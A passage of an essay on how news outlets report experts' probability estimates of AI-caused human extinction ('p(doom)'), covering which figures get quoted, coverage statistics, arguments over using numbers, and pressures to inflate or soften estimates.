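Seven reports from the weeks after Hubinger's post give a rough idea of whose figures outlets used. They come from Axios, Tom's Hardware, CBS News (an initial report and a later feature, *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*), Pakistan's The News International (*Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning*, 2026), Semafor (*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers, 2026) and a Chinese financial news site (*AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, 董). The count covers headlines, summaries and opening passages.

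| Person | Figure | Reports that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | 3 |
| Hinton | 10–20%, or about 10% within ten years | 2 |
| Musk | Up to 20% | 1 |
| Amodei | 25% | 1 |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 0 |
| LeCun | Less than 0.01% | 0 |

Three of the seven reports had no percentage in these places. Chivers used Christiano's phrase "meaningful risk" instead, and The News International put Hinton's name in its headline without a number.

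Neither extreme appears in the seven reports, as one would expect if outlets chose people by their standing. But seven is a very small sample, and most of the reports came from a search for the names Hinton, Musk and Amodei, which was bound to favour those three. All seven also followed a warning from inside Anthropic, which made Hubinger and Amodei obvious people to quote.

The figures in the Axios article average 17.5%, if we use 15% for Hinton, 20% for Musk, 25% for Amodei and 10% for Hubinger. That is only slightly above the mean in the survey of researchers and less than half the mean in Wikipedia's table. Someone who read only such articles would have a fairly accurate idea of the mean answer among researchers, but not of what a typical researcher answered.

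Even a much larger count would not settle the question, because Hinton has a Nobel Prize and Musk is one of the most famous people in the world, while Yampolskiy has neither advantage. A better comparison for Yampolskiy is other computer scientists of his rank. He has discussed extinction on Joe Rogan's podcast, and it is hard to think of an equally senior professor who became widely known for putting the chance at 1%. High figures may therefore help people who aren't already famous get coverage, while famous people get it whatever they say. But Yampolskiy has also spent years working on the subject, which could explain the podcast invitation equally well.

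Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun offer a better comparison because their standing is nearly equal. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Hinton's overall estimate is 10–20%, Bengio's in 2023 was 20%, and LeCun's is close to zero. The Chinese report presented Hinton and Bengio as "godfathers of AI" who were warning about the technology, and didn't quote LeCun, which was natural in an article about warnings. A proper test would count how often each of the three appeared in several years of articles about AI risk, including those in which reporters were looking for a sceptic.

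Reporters do look for sceptics. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the media sometimes cover criticism of the focus on extinction extensively, while academics have given this criticism much less attention. Some writers introduce the subject by contrasting the two extremes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, for example, opens with Yampolskiy and LeCun. Near-zero figures may therefore get coverage when a writer wants a contrast, even though few appear in Wikipedia's table.

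### When one person gives two figures

An estimator's fame can't explain which figure an outlet uses when that person has given more than one. Of the five headlines about Christiano's 2023 interview, three used his 50% estimate and two used his lower one.

In September 2026, Axios used the lower of Hinton's two figures, which is evidence against a preference for extreme estimates. It wrote that Musk, whose range in Wikipedia's table is also 10–20%, had put the risk "as high as 20%". For Amodei it used 25%, the top of his range in the table, but he had given Axios that number himself a year earlier.

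The Chinese report kept the 10% figure but overstated Hinton's support for it. On 10 September, the BBC asked Hinton whether the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years was greater than 10%. According to 董, he replied that 10% was not "unreasonable" and that the risk was very hard to estimate. The summary at the top of the article reported this as a belief that the probability is over 10%. Readers who read only the summary would have thought Hinton agreed with Hubinger.

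These few cases suggest a mild preference for the higher number. They also show that an outlet can exaggerate a famous person's view instead of looking for someone more extreme.

### How much AI news is about extinction

Studies of AI coverage as a whole have counted topics and words. They show how often readers come across the subject of extinction, but they can't show whether coverage favours the most extreme estimators because they haven't counted how often each estimator appears.

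For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

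| Category of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category included loss of control and misaligned AI as well as human extinction. Its 7.2% share amounts to about 1,180 articles, or one in 36 of all the articles about AI in the sample. The model made mistakes, and the researchers kept only categories in which it had found at least 70% of the cases that human readers had identified. They also had to leave out articles behind paywalls, which excluded many serious newspapers. Even so, the existential share would have to be several times larger to match that of jobs or deception.

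Existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles from outlets rated right-wing and 6.8% of those from outlets rated left-wing. Outlets with the least political bias reported less on nearly every kind of risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, examines the United States more closely. When right-wing outlets wrote about failures of AI safety, they tended to stress extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable systems and weak safeguards. The American sample contained only about 460 articles from right-wing outlets. The two papers also cover the same period with similar methods, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

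The tone of AI news became more alarming after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared 5,846 articles from the six months before and after the release, drawn from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. They used software to identify the kind of situation each sentence described, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk.

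Warnings made up as much as three times their earlier share of the descriptions. The proportion of articles with at least one reference to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that increase may come from articles mentioning AI more often, which gives them more chances to refer to a danger. But danger also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of everything the sentences described, and more mentions of AI can't explain that.

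The growth in the amount of AI news had a much larger effect. The sites published an average of 132 articles a month before the release and 842 after it. Multiplying by the proportions that mentioned danger gives:

132 × 0.377 ≈ 50 articles a month

842 × 0.448 ≈ 377 articles a month

A regular reader could have seen more than seven times as many articles mentioning danger, although the share of articles that did so had risen by less than a fifth.

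Most of these dangers had nothing to do with extinction. Two people judged whether AI was the source of the danger in 400 of the sentences about danger. One found that the share in which it was rose from 35% to 64%, and the other found a rise from 31% to 67.5%. Much of the rise came from particular abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Broad or unspecified threats, which are the most likely to include extinction, roughly doubled to about 30%.

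The period also included Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023, when he began to warn the public. If more prominent people give warnings, accurate reporting will contain more warnings. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim to separate changes in the news from changes in how journalists covered it.

### Whether the press stokes panic or neglects the risk

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on media criticism of technology companies, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that the press stokes panic. In June 2023, the cover of Time magazine read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted. An analysis of British headlines from early 2023 found that only 13% were about positive uses of AI.

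Weiss-Blatt also quotes journalists on what their readers chose. A Guardian writer said an article on the worst outcomes of AI had five times as many readers as one on the best outcomes. An essay on "God-like AI" was, according to its author, the most-read story on the Financial Times website on the day it came out. These anecdotes fit the Upworthy finding that negative words attract clicks, but they are weaker evidence. The two Guardian articles differed in more than their outlook, and writers are more likely to mention a success than a failure.

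Her main complaint is that the coverage lacks context. She argues that many of the warnings come from two overlapping movements: rationalism, which grew up around forums such as LessWrong, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charity where it does most good. A few very rich donors have paid for much of their work on AI. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds the person's work. Those are sensible questions, and they apply equally to people with low estimates, such as Andreessen, who gives 0% and runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The answers can help readers decide how much to trust a person's judgement, but they don't show whether the figure is right.

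Shendruk objects to the September 2026 coverage for a different reason, arguing that the extinction figures distract people from what is really going on. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which Nieman Lab republished in May 2024, disputes that alarm dominates AI news, describing the coverage as generally positive, led by industry and often uncritical. One of its main pieces of evidence is a 2018 study of British news, which found that nearly 60% of articles were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements. The study is older than ChatGPT, so it can't show what happened in 2023, but it is evidence against the idea that journalists have always treated AI as a threat.

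People who take the estimates seriously can instead complain that the press neglects extinction. A 5% chance that everyone dies amounts to an expected 400 million deaths, and one in 36 articles about AI seems very little for a danger of that size. Axios pointed out in September 2026 that some of the most influential people in AI had been saying much the same as Hubinger for years. If readers were shocked to learn this, earlier coverage had evidently not reached them.

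One reply is that journalists report events, and an unchanged risk isn't an event. A reporter can interview somebody who has lost a job or been cheated by a cloned voice, but nobody has yet died in an AI takeover. This explains the low share of coverage without justifying it, because the same habit would lead journalists to neglect any disaster that hadn't started. A stronger reply is that the proper amount of coverage depends on how likely extinction is. Someone who agrees with LeCun could reasonably think one article in 36 is far too many.

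The two complaints are partly about different things, because Weiss-Blatt looks at the most prominent stories and those who complain of neglect look at the total. An outlet could ignore extinction for months and then publish a terrifying cover, and both critics would be right. Article counts for 2022 to 2024 fit neglect better than panic, since extinction was a minor topic even among articles about harm. But the counts don't measure readership, and one magazine cover may reach more people than 100 short reports.

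The balance may have changed since then. The largest of these counts stops in October 2024, almost two years before p(doom) became "suddenly mainstream" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

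## How authors and researchers respond to the demand for a number

In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he could put a number on the chance that AI wipes out humanity. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, a post on LessWrong, gives his reply in context. Hinton put the chance somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and laughed. He then called it "not inconceivable" and added that this was all he would say. Although he had declined to give a number, news articles quoted those two words, often without the rest of the exchange.

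### Ways of answering

Toby Ord includes numbers in *The Precipice* because a phrase such as "grave risk" means different things to different readers. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues for giving a number because most people have never heard the arguments about AI and don't know how worried people in the field are. An honest answer to "how likely is AI to kill everyone?" shows them that the arguments deserve attention. The writer, whose own estimate is about 80%, cares much less about whether the number is accurate.

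Jan Leike gave a range of 10–90% in July 2023, while he was helping to lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence. The range rules out confidence in either direction, which was also Holden Karnofsky's point when he used the same two numbers. It is an honest admission of ignorance, but a reader can't tell whether the speaker leans towards 20% or 80%, and an outlet can still print "as high as 90%".

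Yoshua Bengio split the question into parts in 2023. He gave a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level ability within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, but his overall answer was about 20%, so he had presumably allowed for something else. Publishing the parts lets readers ask what that was, but it also gives headline writers more numbers to choose from, as Paul Christiano found with his two answers.

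Heads of AI companies often describe the risk without giving a probability. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it big enough to take seriously, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it worth researching very carefully. Both statements are compatible with 1% and with 50%, which is convenient for someone who runs an AI company because it commits them to very little.

Even people with very high estimates sometimes advise against giving a number. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* discusses such advice from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate is usually reported as more than 95%.

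### The case against p(doom)

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that people worried about AI should drop the term. It can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years or within 200, or the chance that everyone dies soon after someone builds superintelligence. People arguing about the next ten years may disagree about whether language models can ever match human intelligence, while people arguing about what happens after superintelligence already assume that someone builds it and disagree about whether anyone can control it.

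A reader's comment under the post describes how this can hide agreement. Two people both expect AI to take power from humanity without killing everyone, but one counts this as doom and says 90%, while the other counts only deaths and says 5%. In a discussion of *Taboo p(doom)*, a commenter imagines two people who give the same figure but expect different outcomes. One expects AI to kill everyone, and the other expects people to live comfortably but slowly lose control of their future. Preventing these outcomes would probably take different policies.

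Isaac King also thinks numbers put people off. Most people find it odd to attach a percentage to a belief, and if the belief is odd as well, they reject both. He notes that people who warned about climate change and nuclear war mostly kept their probabilities for academic settings. For a general audience he recommends plain sentences such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

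More than two years later, Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", gave no percentage, and got 169 million views. This was one success for plain language, but many of the headlines that followed used Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%", and there is little sign that the figure made the public dismiss the warning. Isaac King called his own post speculation, based partly on arguments on Twitter, where people who reply to such posts are not typical of the public.

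Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the numbers themselves. They describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count past accidents. An astronomer can combine records of thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often a very large one occurs. Someone with neither past cases nor a reliable model can only offer a personal judgement and point to the accuracy of earlier ones. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no such model, so only the third way is available.

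A track record can't settle the matter either, because errors about rare events barely affect it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the chance is one in a million. They calculate that each would have to make about 100 million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

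Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, as people do in a tournament, most of the random variation would cancel out, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. That is far more than anyone makes in a lifetime, so the argument still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on these forecasts, though not to forecasting as an academic activity. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do must justify it to them, and that a guess is not a justification. They add that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

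### What happens without a number

Words obscure disagreement at least as much as numbers do. *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that "I'm optimistic" may mean a chance below 1% to one person and below 20% to another. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. They use the story to show that people interpret the same number very differently. It also supports asking for a number, since no one could have inferred 15% from the word "optimistic" alone.

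Listeners may also take silence for reassurance. Some researchers who think catastrophe is likely are cheerful and rarely mention it, so an acquaintance could easily assume that they see almost no risk. Liron Shapira, who hosts the show Doom Debates, defends asking people for a number for a similar reason. He concedes that the question would be of little use if everyone's answer fell between 10% and 90%, but says that more than a third of his guests fall outside that range or dispute the question itself. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark gave more than 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball less than 0.1%. Shapira thinks this gap explains most of their disagreement about policy. His defence is modest, because it treats the figure as a rough way of sorting people, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether Tegmark should have said 80%.

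*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities for rare or unique events can inform policy. A summary posted under her article adds that these probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress well. That works for progress, which people can check, but it doesn't answer the objection about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasting AI milestones.

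Refusing to use a number also doesn't free a government from acting as if it had one. Suppose that a rule would prevent one in ten AI disasters, each of which would kill 10 million people, and that its cost could have saved 10,000 lives if spent elsewhere. The rule breaks even when the chance of such a disaster, *p*, satisfies:

*p* × 0.1 × 10,000,000 = 10,000

*p* = 1%

A government that rejects the rule because it costs too much is acting as though the chance is below 1%, even if no official has said so. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. In a related comment on their essay, a reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

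They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. This is a respectable political principle, but someone who thinks the builders of a dangerous technology should have to prove it safe would put the burden on the companies. The disagreement is partly about who should bear the burden of proof, and better forecasts wouldn't settle that.

### Pressure to go higher

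A speaker who gives a high figure may get more clicks, a better-selling book or an invitation to a podcast. A less obvious pressure comes from listeners who expect exaggeration. One employee of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, has described lowering the estimates of very worried AI experts before settling on a personal estimate near 5%. The employee pointed out that this adjustment gives the experts a reason to name more extreme figures.

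Suppose that listeners halve every figure they hear:

| Speaker | Believes | Says | Listeners understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Inflates to compensate | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Inflates, and is more worried | 60% | 100% | 50% |

If listeners halve the estimates they hear, a speaker who believes 20% has to say 40% to be understood correctly, and one who honestly says 20% leaves them thinking 10%. If listeners then notice the inflation and start dividing by four, the speaker who believes 20% has to say 80%, and listeners reduce an honest 20% to 5%. Someone who believes 30% would have to say 120%, which is impossible. Eventually all the worried speakers say nearly 100%, and listeners can no longer tell them apart.

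When a reporter prints "40%", the inflated number also reaches readers outside the original audience, who don't know they are supposed to halve it.

It isn't clear that anyone does this. Another participant in the same discussion replied that the incentive could exist but that they didn't see it having any effect, and no well-known estimator seems to have admitted to it. There is more agreement that some people use a high p(doom) to show their commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor say this, as does Isaac King. King's evidence includes a joke on Twitter about a group that excluded people whose figure was too low, but he couldn't find the post again.

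Narayanan and Kapoor also think the way forecasts are scored pushes estimates up. Under one common rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so they think an uncertain forecaster should choose from the top of the range. Their footnote is more exact: under this rule, a forecaster's best answer is the mean of the values they consider possible. Someone who thinks 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible should therefore answer 3.7%, although the middle value is 1%. This is a correct use of probability rather than exaggeration, but it makes the forecaster's answer look more alarming than "probably about 1%".

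### Pressure to go lower

People who give high figures attract ridicule and anger. In a Channel 4 News newsletter, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy (2026) called the head of Anthropic "Doomer Dario" and described him as infamous for his dire predictions. Newport called the rhetoric of Hubinger and his colleagues "deranged" and thought a proposed boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products was a good start. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has told the forecasters to stop. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reported in September that Huang called predictions of AI doom "hurtful". Nvidia earns its money from the AI boom, so Huang has a financial reason to want less talk of disaster.

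Employees can be careful about what they say publicly even when their employer forbids nothing. Hinton said in 2023 that he had left Google to speak freely about the risks. Coxon wrote in his resignation posts, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He named nobody, so outsiders can't check this. His claim fits Samuel Marks's remark that more senior employees tend to be more worried. But Dario Amodei and Hubinger both gave their figures publicly while working for Anthropic, so not every senior person softens the message.

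The pressure can also affect organisations that sell nothing. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that public summaries had understated researchers' views for years. His main example was a 2017 article in which 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI over the next century at 1–10%. Bensinger believed, partly from private correspondence, that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would have put a similar risk above 10%. He compared this to experts playing down their worries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. He argued that each cautious choice might be reasonable, but that together they gave readers a badly skewed picture.

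Bensinger was commenting on a draft by Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith replied that he had a different sense of the experts' views, and that raising a figure for the sake of caution is also a mistake. Another researcher doubted the 80% enough to suggest a bet. Bensinger's institute is known for some of the highest estimates in the field, so he may have overestimated how many others agreed with it. But his general point doesn't depend on the exact share. A writer who quotes only the bottom of a range to avoid sounding alarmist misleads readers as much as one who quotes only the top.

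The pressures to give a higher or lower number mostly affect different people. An author or campaigner gains from being memorable, while an employee or a charity that advises students gains from sounding sensible. Their errors may not cancel out in the news, because that depends on whom reporters quote.

### Hinton's two figures

In June 2024 Hinton told METR that he gives 10–20% rather than his own impression of more than 50% "because there are other people who think it's less."

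Which figure is better depends on its use. Someone who will hear only from Hinton should prefer 10–20%, since it includes what he has learned from people who disagree with him. Someone collecting estimates from several experts should ask for each person's own impression. Suppose three experts privately think 50%, 10% and 6%, an average of 22%. If each moves halfway towards that average before answering, they say 36%, 16% and 14%. The average is still 22%, but the gap between the highest and lowest answers has halved, so the experts appear to agree much more than they do.

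A campaigner may choose a figure for different reasons. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends mentioning Hinton's belief to get people's attention, and uses the figure above 50%. It also describes this as a chance of "killing everyone on the planet", whereas Hinton spoke of "the existential threat", which can include outcomes in which some people survive.

Most outlets use the lower figure, but they have attached it to different outcomes, partly because Hinton has too:

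| When | What the 10–20% referred to | How Hinton qualified it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | The existential threat | It took account of other people's opinions |
| December 2024 | Extinction within three decades | – |
| 2025 | AI taking over | "Just a wild guess" |
| October 2026 | Extinction in the coming decades | He wasn't predicting anything |

The December 2024 figure of 10–20% comes from the Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024). The headline had some basis, since Hinton had earlier spoken of a 10% chance, but he had already given METR the 10–20% figure six months before. When the BBC asked whether he had changed his mind, his answer began "Not really". The "wild guess" comes from an interview quoted by TechSpot.

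In October 2026, Hinton replied to Huang, who had complained that the number wasn't based on science or research. According to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on Hinton's interview with the Guardian, he said he only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He argued that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over, and added that we don't know how serious the risk is, only that it is serious.

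Hinton here concedes much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say, because he is using the number as a stronger way of saying "serious". He had answered similarly in September, when he told the BBC that a figure as low as 1% would be silly but that nobody knows how to make the estimate, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). He also said he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thought it might be ten or less. His 10–20% estimate has stayed the same since 2024, although one would expect such a change to raise the chance of extinction within three decades.

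### Whether coverage has changed anyone's figure

Hinton gave the same 10–20% estimate before and after Coxon's post, and Huang's attack didn't make him lower it. Instead, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. His unchanged estimate is at least evidence that he didn't adjust it in response to public reaction.

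Other people have changed their figures, but rarely in a way that suggests the media caused the change. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave more than 80% in 2023, up from about 20% two years earlier. ChatGPT was released during those two years and news about AI increased hugely, so the timing doesn't show whether he was responding to evidence or publicity. Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10% by May 2022, before ChatGPT and before journalists had started asking for p(doom), so press coverage is an unlikely explanation. Liam Robins raised his figure on Doom Debates, apparently because of the arguments he heard there.

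Coverage has more clearly changed how people present their figures. Christiano and Martin Rees both later had to explain what they meant by theirs, and Hinton now explains the purpose of his.

Researchers could test for pressure directly by asking the same experts for an estimate anonymously and then on the record. If executives give lower figures under their own names, Coxon is right about them. If campaigners give higher figures, publicity is probably raising their estimates. It would be harder to learn whether years of interviews had changed what someone privately believes.

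### Better ways to give and report a figure

Someone giving an estimate can state the outcome, date and condition in one sentence, such as "I think there's about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2040, assuming governments do no more than they do now, and most of my colleagues would give a lower number."

Speakers most easily forget to state their assumptions about how people will respond to the risk. A commenter on another copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* calls this a further ambiguity in the term. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates the problem with an asteroid heading for Earth. If astronomers were certain that a mission could deflect it, the chance of disaster would be close to zero, but a government that cancelled the mission because the chance was low would cause the disaster. A low p(doom) may likewise depend on precautions that nobody has yet taken.

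Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests also asking how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn explains why with the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one of the six sides is certain to have a star, but as many as four could. A person asked for a probability might say one in three, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

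Two experts who both say 25% may therefore mean very different things. One may have strong evidence on both sides, with 25% of it pointing to disaster and 75% against. The other may have almost no evidence, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Both arrive at 25% because 0.1 is a quarter of 0.4, the total for and against. An interviewer could ask Lohn's questions in under a minute. The answers would be just as subjective as a p(doom), but listeners would at least learn how much the expert claims to know.

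Outlets can help by printing more of the answer. For The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, editors asked five experts, reported that three had said no, and printed all five detailed answers. The tally means little, since different editors would have chosen different experts, but readers can see what each expert meant. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish the evidence and reasoning behind their numbers. Where the full answer appears also matters, since reporters didn't use the breakdown that Christiano had already put online. An outlet that prints a percentage in a headline could put the outcome, date and condition directly underneath, where people who don't read the article might still see them.

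Guidance for health reporting already covers similar problems. In 2012, the Science Media Centre, a British charity that helps journalists find scientists, drew up ten guidelines for science and health stories. Under these guidelines, reporters should give the absolute size of a risk, avoid misleading headlines, and not use quotation marks to dress up an overstatement.

Editors may worry that qualifications will put readers off, and press officers may worry that they will reduce news coverage. *Claims of causality in health news*, a 2019 randomised trial by Adams, Challenger and colleagues, tested the second worry on 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For some of the releases, the researchers proposed headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. About 55% of releases got news coverage with or without these proposals. With them, news headlines matched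 the evidence slightly more often, 56% of the time compared with 52%. Many press officers had started writing more cautiously anyway, which made any effect harder to detect.
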